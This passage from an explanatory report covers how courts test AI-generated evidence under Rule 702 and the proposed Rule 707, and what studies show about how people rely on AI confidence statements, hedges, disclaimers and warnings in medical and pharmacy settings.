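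The lawyer could look for an error rate in published tests, but Ceylan and colleagues' study of GPT-5 would not help much, because only about one alert in nine matched a serious rating in the database. Even a better result might fail the Court's requirement of *fit*, that the evidence be valid for the question in dispute. The Court gave the example of the phases of the moon, which can help show whether a night was dark but not whether someone was likely to behave irrationally that night. Similarly, a model that is good at recognising dangerous pairs of drugs may be bad at working out why one patient bled. Fit is much like the FDA's context of use.

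Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets four requirements based on these ideas. Since a 2023 amendment, the party offering an expert has had to show that the expert's testimony more likely than not meets each one.

| Rule 702 requirement | Difficulty with the printout |
|---|---|
| (a) The expertise will help the jury | A sound opinion on the cause would help, but jurors can't tell whether this one is sound |
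| (b) Sufficient facts or data | The paralegal may have left out the doses or the patient's other illnesses |
| (c) Reliable principles and methods | Nobody has measured how often the model is right about the causes of bleeding |
| (d) Reliable application to the case | Nobody can explain how the model got from this patient's details to its conclusion |

The 2023 amendment was a response to courts that had treated these requirements as questions of weight, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Those courts admitted questionable expert testimony and left the jury to decide how much of it to believe.

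### Proposed Rule 707

All this depends on Rule 702, which covers expert witnesses, and the paralegal isn't one. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, says the rule doesn't clearly apply when AI output comes in with a lay witness or with no witness at all. The authenticity rule does require evidence that a process produces an accurate result, but it sets a much lower standard. The hearsay rule is unlikely to help either, since its remedy is cross-examination and a lawyer can't cross-examine a program. A court could therefore test the printout less strictly than it would test a pharmacologist who reached the same conclusion.

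The committee proposed a new federal rule, Rule 707, to close this gap. Its parent body published the text in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate, Bankruptcy, Civil, and Criminal* in August 2025 (Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, 2025). According to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to satisfy Rule 702(a)–(d) if the same conclusion from a witness would count as expert testimony. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

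The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department argued that existing rules already cover AI evidence and that the new one was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

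Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) made almost the opposite complaint, that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer unreliable evidence. A rule that sets conditions for admitting AI output without an expert does suggest that lawyers don't need one.

Critics also disagreed about whether the problem exists. The Justice Department told the committee that it had not yet appeared in court, while a federal public defender, Nicole Owens, said that defenders were already seeing such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed with her. A shortage of reported rulings is weak evidence for the department's view, because there may be no ruling if a lawyer doesn't object to an AI analysis or doesn't realise that a program produced it.

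Owens used phone data to show where a rule should apply. Software that only copies a phone's contents may need no expert. But an AI tool that analyses the phone's messages to infer who knows whom is doing an analyst's work, and Owens wanted it to meet an analyst's standard.

The committee's revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated output, drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

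The draft's explanatory note also lists factors a judge would usually consider, including whether the training data represents the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether it keeps records that allow someone to reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side can access it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. An expert could overcome this by describing the training and showing a low error rate, but the note doesn't specify how low the rate must be.

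On 7 May 2026, the committee decided to discuss the revised draft with AI specialists and litigators in the autumn rather than publish it. Its report to the parent committee's June meeting listed Rule 707 for information only, so the parent committee had no proposal to approve. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

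The autumn conference was scheduled for 15 October in Boston. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, it was meant to examine whether the courts needed Rule 707 at all, as well as a separate draft rule on deepfakes. It is unclear whether the conference led to a formal decision. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), published the day after the conference, still described judges as considering changes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, however, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

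### Two rulings under the old rules

State judges have already dealt with AI evidence under *Frye*. In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a man charged with killing three people outside a bar claimed self-defence. His lawyers offered a bystander's phone video that a videographer had sharpened with AI software. A forensic video analyst for the prosecution testified that the sharpened version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so the software had generated most of the picture.

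The judge excluded the enhanced video. Forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method, and they could not review or reproduce what the software had done. The videographer did not know which videos the software was trained on. The judge also thought the enhanced version would confuse the jury and lead to a trial within a trial about how the software worked. The original recording was still available, so the jury lost little information.

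*Matter of Weber* (2024) was a New York dispute over the management of a family trust. An expert witness had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to check his calculation of the damages, but he could not remember what he had asked it, name its sources or explain how it worked. The judge asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 in a particular fund would have grown to, and the answers ranged from about $948,000 to $951,000. The judge held that any variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability, and that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence in advance so that the court can hold a hearing on it under *Frye*. The judge also considered the expert's damages figures speculative for reasons unrelated to AI.

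The judge's experiment was a poor test of accuracy. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, and three identical wrong answers would have seemed more reliable. Anyone could have checked the calculation with a spreadsheet and the fund's published returns. A much better reason to give the expert's check no weight was that he could not say what he had asked, so nobody else could repeat it.

An expert presented the AI output in both cases, so Rule 707 would not have applied. The rulings give some support to the Justice Department's view that judges can manage with existing rules, but only for cases with an expert to question. Without the videographer and the damages expert, the judges might not have found out how little anyone knew about the software.

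### Error rates in forensic methods

Long before chatbots, courts admitted fingerprint and firearms evidence without good measurements of how often examiners were wrong. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (2016) argued that a claimed match means little without an error rate, and that an examiner's experience or confidence can't replace one.

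For methods that rely on an examiner's judgement, the council wanted *black-box studies*. Researchers give examiners many pairs of samples whose origins are known and count the mistakes, without needing to understand how the examiners reach their conclusions. The council found two suitable studies of fingerprints, one by the FBI and one by the Miami-Dade police, and one of firearms, by the Ames Laboratory. These are their results for samples from different sources, counting only cases in which the examiner reached a conclusion:

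| Study | False matches | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

The error rates in the two fingerprint studies differ by a factor of 25. Many of the Miami-Dade mistakes may have been clerical, but a clerical mistake can also lead to a wrongful conviction. The council accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method, though with a higher error rate than many jurors would expect. It did not accept firearms comparison, because one study was not enough to establish that the method is valid.

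The firearms error rate depends on how one counts inconclusive results. Examiners called another 735 comparisons inconclusive, and counting these as correct would lower the rate from 1.5% to 1.0%. The council left them out because a jury normally hears about a case in which the examiner reached a conclusion, so the relevant number is the selective risk, the error rate among conclusive results.

The Justice Department declined to adopt the council's recommendations on admissibility, and courts have mostly continued to admit both kinds of evidence. But black-box studies suit AI well because they can test a language model that nobody can explain, and far more cheaply than they can test human examiners. The revised Rule 707 applies the same idea by letting validation studies make up for a missing explanation.

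### Where the stakes enter

Rule 702 does not tie the required reliability to the consequences of a mistake. Its "more likely than not" standard is the same in a murder trial as in a dispute over a damaged car. That standard sets how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable, not how often the method must be right.

In practice, courts may scrutinize prosecution experts less strictly than experts in civil cases, even though the stakes are usually higher in criminal cases. Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, surveyed rulings after *Daubert* and found that civil defendants often succeeded in excluding the other side's experts, while criminal defendants seldom did. *Puloka* shows another problem with a uniform rule. The court held a criminal defendant's evidence to the same standard it would have applied to the prosecution's, although wrongly excluding his evidence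 could have helped convict an innocent man.

The standard of proof is where the law takes account of the cost of error. Kaplan (1968), in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*, treated it as a decision threshold. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and that correct verdicts cost nothing. If the probability of guilt is p, convicting has an average loss of 10(1 − p) and acquitting has an average loss of p. Convicting is better when

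p > 10(1 − p),

which gives p > 10/11, or about 0.91. If the innocent person's conviction is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. In most civil cases, a mistake in favour of either side is about equally bad, which gives the familiar threshold of 0.5.

An error rate matters at this stage because it affects how much the evidence changes the probability. Suppose other evidence makes it 10% likely that a suspect left a fingerprint, and that examiners always recognise a true match. Of 1,000 such suspects, 100 left the print, and examiners match all of them. At the FBI study's error rate, examiners also wrongly match about 1.5 of the other 900, so a match is 98.5% likely to be right. At the Miami-Dade rate, they wrongly match about 38, and the likelihood falls to 72%. A judge could admit the fingerprint at either rate, but if it settled the case, 98.5% would justify a conviction under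 the ten-to-one threshold, while 72% would be enough only in a civil court.

A juror who knew the error rate and reasoned this way would lose only time by hearing weak evidence. The argument for excluding it is that real jurors may give it too much weight, particularly if a machine produced it. Under the revised Rule 707, the expert who persuades the judge need not appear before the jury, so the jury could see AI output with nobody to cross-examine about it. The drafters suggest that judges warn jurors not to assume that such output is reliable.

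### Objections to numerical standards

US courts generally refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt. Tribe (1971) argued in *Trial by Mathematics* that stating a threshold would mean announcing how many wrongful convictions society finds acceptable. That is uncomfortable, but leaving out the number doesn't reduce wrongful convictions. His more serious objection is that numbers would lead jurors to neglect evidence that is hard to quantify. Jurors might fix on an AI system's 95%, for example, and forget to ask whether anyone tested it on cases like theirs.

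Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, gives an example that challenges the idea of a probability threshold. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organiser sues one of them at random, with no other evidence. There is a 50.1% chance that this person didn't pay, so if the threshold is anything over 50%, the organiser should win. By the same reasoning, the organiser should win against all thousand, including everyone who paid, which most people find unjust.

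One explanation for why rodeo attendance figures alone don't justify finding that a particular person didn't pay is that the figures would be the same whether or not that person had paid. A fingerprint match is different because it would probably not have occurred if someone else had left the print. A model that attaches 95% to every answer, because 95% of its answers are right, gives the same kind of evidence as the attendance figures, since its score would be the same if this answer were wrong. That matters less to a pharmacy that wants to reduce total harm than to a court that has to justify its verdict to one person.

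The ten-to-one ratio means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. It doesn't predict how many of each mistake a court will make, which depends on the evidence. If 1,000 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty, a court with a threshold of 0.91 convicts them all, including about 50 innocent people, and acquits no guilty ones. One ratio probably doesn't suit every crime either, since both kinds of mistake are worse in a murder case than in a shoplifting case, and not necessarily by the same factor.

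### Using two stages outside court

A hospital could borrow this design for its drug checker. A committee would first use questions like those in the Rule 707 note to decide whether the checker is valid for a given kind of case, such as common tablets for adults. The people who want to use the checker would have to supply the evidence. Staff would then apply a separate decision threshold to each use. They could change a threshold without repeating the validation, as long as the original test was large enough to support the new one.

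A court can admit a method that is wrong 5% of the time because jurors will then combine its result with other evidence. The dispensing machine has no such second stage. It acts on the model's answer alone, so the hospital committee has to apply the 0.999 threshold itself.

A hospital also has no opponent checking the tools it buys. In the lawsuit over the bleed, the pharmacy pays a lawyer to find everything wrong with the printout. When a hospital buys a drug checker, the supplier wants to sell it and the managers may already have budgeted for the savings, so someone independent needs the time and access to look for faults.

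In other ways, the hospital has an easier task than a court. A court has to rule for one side even when the evidence is poor, while a drug checker can pass a doubtful case to a pharmacist. The hospital can also count the mistakes in a sample of last month's answers, but a court rarely finds out whether its verdict was right.

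## How people read confidence statements and warnings

A hospital committee can validate a drug checker and set a threshold for each use, but someone still has to read each answer and decide how to act on it. A confidence statement helps only if it changes decisions that would otherwise be wrong. *Over-reliance* means acting on a wrong answer because a system gave it, and *under-reliance* means rejecting a right one. A warning can easily reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance.

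### What readers can tell from an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can tell from an answer's wording whether it is right. In experiments, 301 participants read a model's answers and explanations, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with confidence scores based on the model's token probabilities, which participants didn't see.

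The scores for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. The models' explanations therefore left out much of the available information about the models' errors.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, which may be partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of confidence scores, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and anyone used to a more reliable chatbot would guess too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUROC, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

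Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had about 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version stated only the model's confidence. Across all three models, readers' AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the confidence statement.

Readers judged the model's answers better when the wording matched the model's score, so that a low score came with "I am not sure". The researchers found this afterwards by selecting only the ratings where wording and score agreed, so nobody used a system that worked this way. The participants' own answers to the questions didn't improve. They usually followed the model, and when they overruled it they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Recognising a doubtful answer is not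 much use without a better source, and these participants had only their own knowledge.

### Right answers and right decisions

A randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, found a large gap between the knowledge in language models and what people do with the models' help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) summarises the trial, which gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and choose what to do about it. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever resources they normally would.

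On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose an appropriate course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases respectively, no better than the control group. The three models are old, and current ones would probably score higher on their own, but that wouldn't necessarily help people if the problem is in the conversation. A patient may leave out a symptom, or may read the right diagnosis without recognising that it's the important part of the reply. A test with a scripted patient could reveal the first problem but not the second.

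Training doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented patients, with GPT-4o available. Physicians whose GPT-4o suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower than the others. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations made 111 medical students less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly help.

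The reliability of outputs and the reliability of decisions therefore need separate measurements. Let p be the share of a system's answers that are right. Let a be the share of people's decisions that are right when the answer is right, and b the share that are right when the answer is wrong. The reliability of the decisions is then

pa + (1 − p)b.

Testing the model alone gives only p. An experiment from 2023 provides rough values for a and b. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some had no AI, while the rest saw answers from a fictional search engine that was right on four of the eight. For two of the groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but"). These are the shares of correct decisions:

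| What participants saw | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

With the values in the first two rows, access to the system improves decisions only if more than about 75% of its answers are right. Even if every answer were right, people would decide correctly only 88.5% of the time, which is below the pharmacist's threshold of 90%. These figures are extrapolations and may not hold, because people would probably treat a system differently once they knew how often it was wrong.

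One reason for the low b is that people with AI answers did less research. Only 19% of them reported searching the internet themselves, compared with 93% of people without AI.

### When a hedge is worth adding

First-person hedges raised people's overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. General hedges raised it to 67.9%, but that increase could be due to chance. People who saw first-person hedges also did better on wrong answers that had no hedge, so occasional admissions of doubt may have made them more careful with every answer. They also became less willing to use the system.

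Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. A hedge that appeared mainly on wrong answers should help more. In the table, a first-person hedge lowered users' accuracy by 3 percentage points when the answer was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the answer was wrong. These figures suggest that hedging increases the number of correct decisions only if fewer than about 74% of the hedged answers are right. An app that hedged every answer, when 95% of them were right, would make its users slightly less accurate.

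When the stakes are higher, the same hedge is worth adding to more reliable answers. If following a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the hedge is worth adding until about 96% of the answers are right. So hedging the drug answer, which is 95% likely to be right, would do more harm than good for the student but might be worthwhile for a pharmacist with no time to look it up. These break-even points are imprecise because they depend on imprecise estimates of the differences between hedged and unhedged answers.

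### Disclaimers

A disclaimer is less informative than a hedge because it usually stays the same whatever the answer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often answers included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. In early 2025 they put 500 real patients' questions to models released since 2022, asking each question three times. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from models released in 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

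The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and even that model added a disclaimer to only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, so the student and the pharmacist would hardly ever have seen one. The paper reports a similar fall for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit its other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, still added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. Even if the other three models had added none, the average would be near 10%.

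Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to see a doctor, which is still common. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models and found that 85% recommended consulting a professional, while 11% contained a disclaimer. The use of disclaimers varied widely between models, and Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91% of its answers. Models recommended a professional less often when the question came from a clinician (66%) than from a patient or caregiver (95%), which is sensible if the person really is a clinician.

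The loss of disclaimers matters only if they worked. The best direct test is a randomised trial, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026). Medical students who saw that standard warning followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much as students who didn't. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result in an experiment on misinformation, where a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't reduce the influence of the false claims they read.

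In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found a larger effect from a disclaimer that stayed on screen while 400 people worked on logic and estimation problems. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, the disclaimer reduced over-reliance in some conditions but generally didn't help people distinguish good advice from bad.

Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them is a poor substitute for watching what they do. In a small survey, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), respondents rated a disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was none, and at 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one. Some took the warning as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more.

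### Percentages, words and colours

People seem to make little use of a stated probability, even though it gives them the most information and lets each reader compare it with their own threshold. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a percentage, others a "high" or "low" label, a speech bubble, or a sentence about what sources agreed on. Across these designs, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62, although in the percentage version the two levels were 85% and 30%. No design clearly beat the others on perceived accuracy, and people trusted answers with percentages slightly less than those with labels. The study measured ratings, so it can't show whether people would have acted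 on the answers.

Readers disagree about what a confidence percentage means. In interviews with eight people, some understood it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. A reader who believes this will over-rely on the answers with the highest scores. People lost more trust in a chatbot when an answer labelled as high-confidence turned out to be wrong, so these errors could also lead to under-reliance later.

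Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong, and measured whether people accepted them. People who saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer accepted 55% of the wrong answers and 77% of the right ones. Without a score, people accepted 52% and 83%. The score reduced neither over-reliance nor under-reliance, and the small differences could be due to chance. The score came from the model's stated confidence, which is often badly calibrated, so a better score might have helped more.

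Words avoid false precision, and intelligence agencies try to make readers agree on their meaning by defining them. The US directive on analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, assigns a range of probabilities to each phrase. Here is how the scale would work for the three users of the drug answer:

| Phrase | Probability | Student (0.5) | Pharmacist (0.9) | Machine (0.999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
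| Almost certain | 95–99% | Act | Act | Withhold |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Act | Unclear | Withhold |
| Likely | 55–80% | Act | Withhold | Withhold |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Unclear | Withhold | Withhold |
| Unlikely, or any lower phrase | 1–45% | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

A scale that expresses probabilities in words works when no user's threshold for acting falls inside the range a word covers. If a pharmacist's threshold falls inside the range for "very likely", acting on every such answer means accepting some that are only 80% likely to be right, and rejecting them all means losing some that are 94% likely to be right. A machine that must be more than 99% certain before it acts could never act on this scale, because the scale stops at 99%.

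Readers who haven't seen the definitions of confidence phrases will supply their own. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is surprising, but all the rates are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. *Rel-A.I* (2024) found that people also relied more on answers to calculation questions and on models that seemed more competent. Software that chooses hedges automatically may misjudge how people will read them if nobody has tested the phrases on people. Yeh and colleagues, for example, had language models rate how confident each phrase sounded.

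A traffic-light label is quicker to read than either, but someone has to decide where green begins. A threshold of 90% suits the pharmacist, but it makes the student reject useful answers and would be far too lenient for the machine. Whoever sets the threshold is also accepting answers on the reader's behalf, which Jeffrey thought scientists shouldn't do. Readers may also take green to mean "checked" or "safe", and yellow doesn't indicate what they should do.

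In the closest study on colour, Villavicencio and colleagues shaded each word red according to the model's uncertainty about it. With the shading, people accepted more right answers (89%, up from 83%) but also more wrong ones (57%, up from 52%), and their accuracy didn't improve. This may be because readers treated the unshaded words as verified. The shading was also based on token probabilities, which are a weak guide to whether an answer is right.

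### Lists of uses and forced checks

Readers can learn from a list of suitable uses which kinds of answers to doubt, though the list doesn't score each answer. The best evidence that such a list helps is indirect. Blanchard and colleagues review 2023 experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which short descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. The error rate for hospital injections in the sample entry would be one such description.

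Readers could still misuse such a list by assuming that anything it doesn't exclude is safe. If it excludes injections and children, a pharmacist might reasonably assume the answer applies to pregnant women and rely on it too much. A patient might also reject a good answer because their case sounds like an excluded one. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared people's scrutiny of risky and safe topics in the same experiment, so it is unclear how well readers apply such distinctions without help.

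A forced check makes readers do something before acting, such as giving their own answer first or opening a source. This is closer to the human review that companies' usage policies require. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which prompts to stop and think reduced over-reliance, though people liked them less. But extra effort alone may not help people decide which answers to trust. In one condition tested by Bo and colleagues, the advice implied the answer without stating it, so participants had to work it out. This could also reduce over-reliance, but it generally didn't improve their ability to tell when the advice was right.

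Checking an AI's answer works better if it brings in new information. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. But people often don't open sources, and more detail from the model can discourage them further. When Villavicencio and colleagues showed a separate uncertainty score for each step of the model's reasoning, the share of questions on which people clicked a link fell from 56% to 32%.

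A required checkbox that says "I have verified this answer" is a weak check, because a busy pharmacist will learn to tick it without looking. Pharmacy software could instead hide the model's answer until the pharmacist has recorded the database's answer. This would reduce under-reliance as well as over-reliance, since the database can confirm a right answer that the pharmacist would otherwise have doubted. The software's owner could test this procedure by occasionally planting wrong answers in training sessions and counting how many go unnoticed. For a student, the same procedure would mostly waste time, unless the student needs to learn how to look things up.
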